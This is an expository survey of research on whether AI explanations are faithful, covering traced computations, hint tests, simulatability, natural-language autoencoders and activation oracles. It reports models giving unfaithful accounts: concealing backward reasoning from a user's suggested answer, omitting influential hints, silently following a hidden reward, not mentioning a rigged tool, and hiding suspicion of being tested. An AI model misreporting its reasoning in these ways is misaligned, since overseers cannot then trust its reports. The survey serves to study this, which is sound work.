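The designer chooses readable features z_i, such as pixels, and the network supplies a coefficient π_i(x) for each. In one test, a PiNet estimated how much of a satellite image was under water. It gave every pixel a value between 0 and 1 for water and added up the values to get its prediction. The map of these values is the explanation.

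The PiNet learned only from the total flooded area in each image, yet its maps marked 80% of the water. A similar network trained on hand-drawn maps marked 90%. The task suits the method unusually well, because training a network to get the area right strongly favors marking the right pixels.

In a simpler task, Lobet and Chiaromonte trained networks to detect whether a picture contained a triangle. One version was highly accurate, but its maps located triangles hardly better than chance. The map still produced the prediction, as the design required. However, the early layers had already computed the answer and passed it on through the coefficients, without marking where the triangle was. This is also leakage, through coefficients instead of concept scores.

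Redesigning the final part of the network to preserve the layout of the image produced maps that did mark the triangles. Showing the network just 25 correct maps during training made its own maps nearly perfect. Every version guaranteed that the prediction was built from the explanation, so the improvement came from other features of the design and training.

A map can mark the right object without showing how the network found it. Lobet and Chiaromonte give the example of a picture of a cat beside a litter box. The map may highlight only the cat, even though the network needed the litter box to find it. To check for this, they keep only the highlighted parts and run the network again. If the litter box mattered, removing it may change the map and the answer. Training a PiNet to give the same map both times made its answers much more stable under this test.

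## Language models explaining their own answers

A language model's answers don't have to pass through a layer of named concepts. The model can still explain any answer on request, because an explanation is more text for it to generate. In 2025, researchers compared one of these explanations with the computation behind the answer. They asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word, and it correctly replied "95".

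To trace how it got there, they rewrote the model's activations as combinations of learned patterns, much as FaCT does for photographs. They then calculated how strongly each pattern promoted later patterns and the answer itself. Two paths ran in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the sum. A pattern for adding something near 57 promoted one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which promoted one for sums near 92.
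2. The other path found the last digit. A pattern for numbers ending in 9 promoted one for adding a 6 and a 9, which promoted one for sums ending in 5.

Together these pick out 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The trace showed nothing like carrying. The trace leaves out part of the computation, but an intervention supports what it shows about the last digit. The pattern for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model completed a journal citation whose year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

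The researchers think the explanation differed from the method because the model learned them in different ways. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people write about carrying. It learned to add through training that pushed its weights towards correct answers, whatever internal steps this produced. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method, and someone who had seen only the question and the answer could have written the same explanation.

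Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices with a "Clock" algorithm. If so, the schoolroom account would be wrong for those models too.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Haiku explained its sum after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) calls this order "predict-then-explain". In the opposite order, "explain-then-predict", the model writes its reasoning first and computes every later word, including the answer, partly from that text. If Haiku had begun with "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", its answer could have depended on those words, and the account of carrying might have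 been true.

That is not guaranteed, because the model can also work directly from the question, much as CA-SoftNet's second network works directly from the image.

Written reasoning can also misrepresent where its steps came from. The researchers who traced the addition asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Haiku's reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8, which produces that answer. According to the trace, the model had obtained 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the patterns for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the reasoning changed to reach the new number.

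In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the root, and it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested. Its written reasoning about the cosine looks just as sound. The researchers chose the cosine problem because they expected something like backward reasoning, so the example doesn't show how common such reasoning is.

### Deleting or altering the reasoning

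An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on the reasoning before it by changing the reasoning and keeping the question the same. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by deleting parts of models' written reasoning or inserting mistakes into it. Suppose a model's reasoning includes "6 + 9 = 15" and leads to the answer 95. If someone changes that step to "6 + 9 = 14", a model that relies on the text should answer 94. A model that still answers 95 either corrected the mistake or did not depend on that step.

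A change in the answer shows that the model used the altered step, but not that the reasoning mentioned everything else that mattered. Haiku's answer to the cosine problem might well have changed if someone had replaced the 0.8, even though the text concealed how the model had arrived at that number.

Deleting a step from a model's written reasoning leaves the fact stated in that step in the model's weights. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore train the model to forget the fact and check whether its answer changes. Bhan and colleagues point out that this test works only if the training removes that fact and nothing else.

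None of these tests applies to an explanation written after the answer, because changing the explanation can't alter an answer that already exists. Researchers test such explanations by changing the question instead.

### Inserting a factor and looking for it in the explanation

Turpin and colleagues (2023) pushed models towards particular answers by adding features to the questions, and found that the models' explanations did not mention these features. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of test with the question of whether someone called Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did so to be helpful or to take credit.

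Suppose a model is asked why Jordan stayed late and answers "to be helpful". The experimenter then adds one word, saying that Jordan "secretly stayed late", and the model's answer changes to "to take credit". A faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, the test would have detected no effect from the added word, and the explanation should not present it as a reason.

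Here are invented results for 200 questions, each with one inserted word.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | 80 | 20 |
| The word did not change the answer | 14 | 86 |

Cheah and colleagues score a model by the correlation between the two distinctions, a measure called Phi-CCT. With a and b for the counts in the top row and c and d for those in the bottom row,

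φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

which here gives (80 × 86 − 20 × 14) / √(100 × 100 × 94 × 106) ≈ 0.66. If the model had mentioned the word in 10 of the cases where it changed the answer and 8 of those where it didn't, φ would be only 0.03.

Many studies use only the top row. *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers 12 models and six kinds of hint, defines its faithfulness rate as the share of hint-influenced responses whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. In the example, this rate is 80%. The rate shows how often an influence goes unmentioned, but a model that mentioned every inserted word would score 100% without distinguishing the words that mattered, a strategy that earns no credit under Phi-CCT.

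Both measures assume that the inserted word caused the change. Cheah and colleagues have the model always choose the most probable next word, so that two runs on the same question give the same answer. But an insertion may also make the model rely on another part of the question, and an explanation that cites that part would then be partly right.

### Hints mentioned in the reasoning but not in the answer

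*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) applies the hint test to models trained to reason at length. These models write a block of reasoning and then a separate answer for the user, so they can mention the hint in the reasoning, the answer, both or neither. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts how often each of these four outcomes occurred in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model.

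| Mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of cases, compared with 88% for someone who also read the reasoning. In 5,820 cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, even though the hint appeared in two places in the text from which the model generated the answer. This supports the warning that an omission doesn't prove the explaining computation lacked the information.

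The 88% figure probably overstates how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. The count relies on keywords that refer to the hint, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that it affected the answer. For example, "The professor suggests B, but I should check" would count whether or not the model then picked B because of the professor.

### Comparing explanations with internal states

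Tests that only change the text can't show what a model computed on the way to its answer. Bhan and colleagues tried to check this with questions that need one intermediate fact. To complete "The country of origin of the movie maker that directed the movie Persona is", a model could first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. They tested two small models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, as follows:

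1. The model gave its answer and then a short justification, from which another language model extracted the linking name.
2. The researchers took the activations from seven layers at the last token of the film's title, where earlier work had located the intermediate step.
3. They fed these activations back into the model, which translated them into words.
4. They counted the explanation as faithful if any of the translations contained the name it had given.

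By this measure, only 22.8% of the smaller model's explanations and 23.6% of the larger model's were faithful. In about 40% of the cases where the larger model answered correctly, its explanation named the right person but the translations did not. Bhan and colleagues call this behaviour an "explainer parrot", because the model seems to repeat the expected explanation once it has the answer.

Their own figures suggest a milder reading. When the larger model was right, the translations contained the correct linking name only 28.6% of the time, and the explanation gave the same name in almost all of those cases (28.5% of all correct answers). In the other cases, the model may have gone straight from *Persona* to Sweden, or the name may have been in an activation that nobody translated. Bhan and colleagues warn that they may have searched too small a part of the network.

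The agreement isn't strong evidence of privileged access either. Bergman did direct *Persona*, so an explanation drawn from general knowledge would match a correct internal state anyway. Also, the researchers' five kinds of case are supposed to exclude one another, but their percentages for the larger model add up to 104%.

### Reports of strain

Models also report on their current condition, with statements such as "I'm uncertain" or "I'm frustrated". Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether such reports follow what is happening in a task. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt and required something new each time. With every action, they also had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

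Some runs included a tool described as clearing accumulated strain and restoring a neutral state. The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the study's 200 runs succeeded. Yet by a model's next action after using it, the model's rating had fallen by an average of 1.17 points. A tool for checking the system's status produced smaller drops, and none for Claude Opus 4.5. When the first tool kept its soothing description but returned a neutral message, ratings still fell by 1.29 points, so the description alone was enough to produce the full effect. In two of the models, an explicit instruction to rate only the progress of the task did not suppress the effect.

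Part of the drop may come from when the models used the tool. Its description recommended using it when strain was elevated, and unusually high ratings tend to fall afterwards anyway. But with this tool available, ratings were lower over the whole session in all four models, which timing alone wouldn't explain.

The ratings therefore can't be used to measure progress. They could still accurately reflect the model's internal state, because the description might change that state, much as a placebo can change how much pain a patient feels. Szeider leaves this possibility open. The study also concerns reports of a condition rather than explanations of answers, so it can't show that such explanations are unfaithful.

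### Using explanations to predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests reveal less as models improve. A test that depends on the model following a misleading hint can't measure anything once models ignore such hints. They quote Anthropic's October 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, in which the company reported having no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

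Their alternative is a test of simulatability, meaning whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in other cases. A model receives a short description of, say, a heart patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its prediction. A second model, the predictor, then sees a slightly different patient and guesses how the first model will classify that one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If Acc is the share of correct guesses, the normalised simulatability gain is

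NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

An NSG of 1 means explanations make predictions perfect, 0 means they don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions less accurate. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33.

The second case has to be close to the first, or the predictor will need knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. This doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will judge a pea to be as heavy as a dollar bill, because it leaves out how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues therefore used pairs of real records that differed in at most two details. They took 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets, covering diabetes,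 heart disease, breast cancer, income, employee turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas.

They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved an NSG of 35.6%, but even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%.

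The benefit varied widely by subject, from an NSG of 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it would not intervene because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Both choices killed the men, but a reader relying on its explanation would have predicted that it would continue straight again.

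Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong guess. About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. They did not appear to conceal prejudice, since changing someone's race, sex or age in the income task did not make them more common. In the breast cancer task, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made them 1.83 times as likely, while changing the degree of malignancy, which affected the models' answers most, made no difference.

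### Explanations written by other models

The predictors might have benefited from any sensible explanation of the answer. To check this, Mayne and colleagues swapped each explanation for one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This resembles the comparison between the women who read the job application and the observers who did not. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the benefit remained after the swap.

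| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's | Benefit that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and a difference this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage also held for Gemma 3 models, which don't write reasoning before they answer, so it can't come only from rereading written reasoning. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide.

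The advantage is real but small. For a predictor that is right 70% of the time without help, 3 points of NSG amount to about one extra correct guess in every 110. The advantage may also come from general beliefs that shape both a model's answers and its explanations. If a model has learned to treat chest pain as the main sign of heart disease, its explanation would fit its later answers better than another model's would, even if it drew on nothing from the computation behind the particular answer. The other models also explained their own answers and had no chance to study the model they were standing in for. An observer who had seen thousands of that model's past answers might have explained them as well as the model did, or better.

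### Why explanations can be useful and unfaithful

A model can do well on the prediction test and badly on hint tests because the tests sample different cases. Hint tests involve influences that a sensible explanation would leave out. The prediction test mostly uses ordinary influences, such as blood pressure or education, which a sensible explanation would probably include.

A model might rely on ordinary medical signs in 95 of 100 cases and on a hint from the user in the other five, but always cite medical signs. Its explanations would help an observer predict its decisions in most of the 95, so its NSG could be high. A hint test would cover only the other five, where the explanations never mention the real cause. Other models' explanations also helped observers, which fits this picture, since most of what predicts a model's decisions is apparently common knowledge about the subject.

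The prediction test also can't check claims about internal steps. "I carried the 1" and a description of Haiku's two paths would let a reader predict equally well that it will answer 96 to 37 + 59. An explanation may also help a reader predict answers without naming their cause. If the model calls a patient a borderline case, the reader can infer that a small change might reverse its answer, but not which sign it relied on.

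So a clinician who wants to know how a model will treat the next patient has some reason to read its explanations. Those explanations would be much less useful to an investigator looking for an influence that the model doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues say that their results are averages from settings where models had no clear reason to misreport, and may not apply to models that try to obscure their reasoning.

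### Training models to mention what influenced them

Since the insertion test produces a score, researchers can train models to do better on it. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either random words, such as "secretly", or hints towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They then gave the model its own answer, had it write an explanation, and rewarded it for mentioning insertions that had changed the answer and leaving out those that had not. The insertion had changed the answer in half of the examples.

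The table gives Phi-CCT before and after training. The new datasets contain types of question that the models had not seen in training.

| Model and insertion | Familiar datasets, before | After | New datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, hints | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, hints | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

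Training clearly improved the explanations on familiar kinds of question, but on new kinds it clearly helped only with hints. Cheah and colleagues claim that Llama became somewhat better at disclosing hints after training on random words, with a score of 0.178. In their results table, however, that score is for a model trained on hints and tested on random words, and there is almost no change for training on random words and testing on hints.

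They also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On familiar datasets, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the real effect of random words rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But these models still failed to mention the influence when asked for an explanation, and often wrote that the word had not affected the decision. Identifying an influence when asked about it directly is evidently a separate skill from mentioning it in an explanation.

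Some of the gains may be smaller than they seem. Before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions affected the models' answers. Those answers may have shifted since, but they did not measure this. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned no influence, and these may leave out context that a reader needs.

Training on hints has a further problem, because a model could get most of the reward without any information about how it chose its answer. The hint always names a wrong answer, so if the model's answer matches the hint, the hint probably changed it, and if the answer is something else, the hint probably had no effect. A model could therefore score well, even on new datasets, by learning the rule of mentioning the teacher whenever it agreed with the teacher. No such rule exists for random words, which might be why training on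 them did not carry over. Cheah and colleagues checked whether the models were copying the question or just shortening their explanations, but neither check would detect this shortcut.

An explanation produced by the rule would often be true, and it would help a user more than one that never mentioned the teacher. But anyone with the transcript could infer the same explanation. To test whether a model uses more than the transcript, an experimenter has to change the model's internal states without changing the text.

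## Translating a network's internal states into words

Several recent designs give the explaining layer a language model's activations. Explanations based on these activations can mention facts that never appeared in the text. But the explaining layer is also a language model with general knowledge, so it can fill gaps with plausible guesses.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The first turns its input into a more compact form, and the second is trained to rebuild the input from that form alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder developed at Anthropic whose compact form is a few paragraphs of English.

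The first network, the verbaliser, is a copy of the model under study. It receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation, with the activation itself in place of one token. The second network, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer that the activation came from. It reads only the verbaliser's text and outputs a list of numbers as long as the original. Training goes as follows:

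1. A program runs the model on ordinary text, records activations from a middle-to-late layer, and scales each one to length 1.
2. For the warm start, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to produce this summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
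3. The verbaliser writes explanations of new activations, without any summaries to imitate.
4. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation, and the program measures the error.
5. The program adjusts the verbaliser to make low-error explanations more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error further. It also penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat.

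Without the warm start, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been trained on inputs where an activation takes the place of a token. In some early runs without it, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. But the warm start trains the verbaliser to imitate summaries by Opus 4.5, which are guesses about what a model might be processing, since Opus 4.5 is given only the snippet.

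With h for the original activation, ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation, the loss and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

L = E‖h − ĥ‖², FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences and E is the average over many activations. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average.

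As an invented example, suppose each activation has two numbers and there are only two passages, one about a rabbit with activation (1, 0) and one about a mouse with activation (0, 1). The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each activation is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor turns "a rabbit" into (0.8, 0.2) and "a mouse" into (0.4, 0.6), the squared errors are 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The average error is 0.2, so the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

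For real models, the warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. That is high for a few paragraphs of text, but the reconstruction still misses 20% to 40% of the variation, and a decision could depend on the missing part.

### Editing an explanation to change what a model does

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an explanation described something the model was using by editing the explanation and looking for a change in behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had started the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

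The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α controls the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked in only about half the trials, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

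This is evidence that the explanation captured part of the model's plan, but the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations supplied no numbers, but it made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

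They also compared explanations with other evidence from inside the model. They once gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A trace like the one that showed how Haiku added 36 and 59 supported this explanation. A pattern for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the final answer more than the pattern for the tool's result did.

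The model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify, because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of many responses and counted a response if any of the 50 explanations mentioned being tested. By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, its output never mentioned the suspicion. Pushing the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested raised the figure, and pushing them in the opposite direction lowered it. The explanations therefore reflect something relevant in the activations, but the percentages do not measure how strongly or how often the model suspects a test.

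### False sentences that reconstruct well

A successful edit is evidence only for the claim that was edited. The explanation of the couplet also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. The training does nothing to prevent such invented details, because it rewards any text from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

In the two-passage example, the verbaliser could write "a carrot" for the rabbit and "some cheese" for the mouse. The reconstructor would learn to turn these into (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the FVE would still be 0.6, even though neither passage mentioned food. Šekrst and Geld (2026) distinguish between identifying an activation and describing it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The nickname "Tiny" can identify a very tall man to everyone who knows him while misleading a stranger about his height.

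Slava Chalnev independently built a similar system, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's explanations were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Chalnev concluded that the two networks were working together, but not that the descriptions were good. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations classified them better than the system that wrote the explanations did.

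Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often explanations were wrong about the input text by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text and check them. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of claims about general themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. For instance, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included a real chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

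Two signs help a reader judge whether a claim in an explanation is true. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim generally harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The effect of deletion was too noisy to verify individual sentences. The rate of confabulation stayed roughly flat with further training, although false claims seemed to contribute less to reconstruction, which suggested that the rate would fall.

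*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports a worse result for the same recipe on three open models, where confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The explanations also became more useful for making predictions, so training can make an explanation more informative and less accurate at the same time.

An informal experiment with the open model Qwen 3.6-27B suggests how this can happen. About 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in its explanations had no support in the text. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07, so the reconstructor was getting much of its information from the false details. If the verbaliser always mentions a certain king when an activation concerns a certain royal court, the reconstructor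 can learn that his name indicates that court, whether or not he appears in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the order or exact choice of words, but the name of a king would survive all three changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the original reconstructor's score with that of one trained independently. An independent reconstructor would probably turn "a carrot" into an activation about carrots, so it would expose an arbitrary code like the one in the two-passage example. It might not expose a false name closely related to the true subject, because the name would lead any reconstructor to roughly the right activation.

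The warm start also has a lasting effect. In an informal replication with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, researchers replaced the initial summaries with deliberately false ones. The autoencoder still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 after ordinary summaries, but only 0.7% of its final claims were accurate, compared with 7.6%. When the researchers instead added praise of ancient Carthage to the summaries, training removed nearly all of it. Training seems to remove material that doesn't help reconstruction but keep false material that does. The false summaries may have helped partly because they usually quoted the passage's last word correctly.

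All these error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. They don't measure how often the verbaliser is right about what a model is planning or suspects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains. They recommend looking for repeated themes and testing important claims by other methods.

### Learning to answer questions about activations

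Another approach trains a model to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers the researchers already know. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) call this model an activation oracle. It receives one or more activations from the model under study, with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and replies in words.

To insert an activation v, the program adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

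h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

This scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different layers all arrive at a suitable strength. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an instruction that the model had received, such as to act like a pirate
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true
- requests to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation came from

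They then tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. Each of 20 models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle had not seen activations from any model with a secret, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined internal states. On another task, which involved hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracles also did at least as well as the best methods that need no access to activations. One such method is much simpler and has the model continue a user's message that begins "The secret is".

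An oracle might answer correctly by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation and then answering from that text, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it interpreted what the model was computing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts about 100 invented people and then collecting activations from a prompt that gave only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked the oracle for facts that existed only in the model's weights, such as that person's favourite food or country of origin.

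For the open models, accuracy was about 14% with a fully trained oracle and 5% with an untrained one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 35%. When asked directly, the open models could answer more than 80% of such questions. The oracles therefore recovered some information that was not in the text, but missed most of what the models knew. Perhaps a model doesn't retrieve someone's favourite food until a question calls for it, so the activations would not contain it.

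Oracles often guess wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. An oracle can also use the details in a specific question to make up a false answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can build a plausible reply around the word "Russian".

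The verbaliser receives no such cue, which helps when researchers do not know what to look for. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

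Neither approach is necessarily better than reading what the model wrote. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Karvonen and others in which tools that read activations were no better than transcripts for predicting how models would behave in altered situations. It also cites evidence that a program with no access to a model's internal states can solve the standard tests for such tools.

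### Learning to predict the effects of interventions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, checked explanations against experiments on the model itself. They used three tasks:

1. In feature description, the explainer receives a pattern from the model's activations and has to describe the inputs that make it active. For a pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
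2. In activation patching, the researchers replace some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with activations for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the model's answer changes and what it becomes.
3. In input ablation, the explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "Hint: B". It has to predict how the model's answer would differ without the hint.

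The explainers learned from the outcomes of these experiments, so the training rewarded explanations only if they matched what happened in a particular model, however human they sounded.

The table shows results for feature description, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model under study. The first score compares descriptions with reference labels. For the other two, another language model uses the description to predict where in a text the feature will be active, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. All scores are multiplied by 100.

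| Explainer | Agreement with labels | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning activations | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the label of the most similar known pattern | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
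| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The same model did much better than Qwen, and better than the far larger Llama-3.1-70B. It also learned from less data. With 0.8% of the training patterns, it reached 71% of its final agreement with the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

For the other two tasks, the model under study was Qwen3-8B. These are the percentages of cases in which the explainer got the whole answer right.

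| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen's explanations indicated that the hint had made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that it did in about half. Training was therefore essential, as it was when Cheah and colleagues taught models to mention hints. Unlike those models, Li's explainers were not shown the answer they were explaining, so they could not simply check whether it matched the hint.

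### Do models have privileged access to themselves?

Comparing a model's explanations of itself with another model's explanations of it resembles Nisbett and Bellows's comparison of readers with observers. Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations. An earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues supports a similar conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, which it did more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour.

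Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude models could detect changes to their own activations without being trained to do so. He told a model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its mind, then on some trials added a pattern to its activations that represented a concept, such as the concept of writing in capital letters. The models sometimes reported an injection when there was one, and rarely did when there wasn't. They could not have based those reports on the transcript, because the injected pattern wasn't in the text.

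Other results show no such advantage. Song and colleagues had models judge whether sentences were grammatical. These judgements matched the models' own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Models were also no better at working out the setting that controls how random their own output is than at doing so for other models.

Even where a model does explain itself best, the reason may be that it shares a representational space with the model under study, not that it observes its own processing. Models that share a space use the same patterns of numbers for the same things. Every network learns its own patterns, so Qwen has to learn Llama's before it can describe Llama's activations, while a copy of Llama already uses them.

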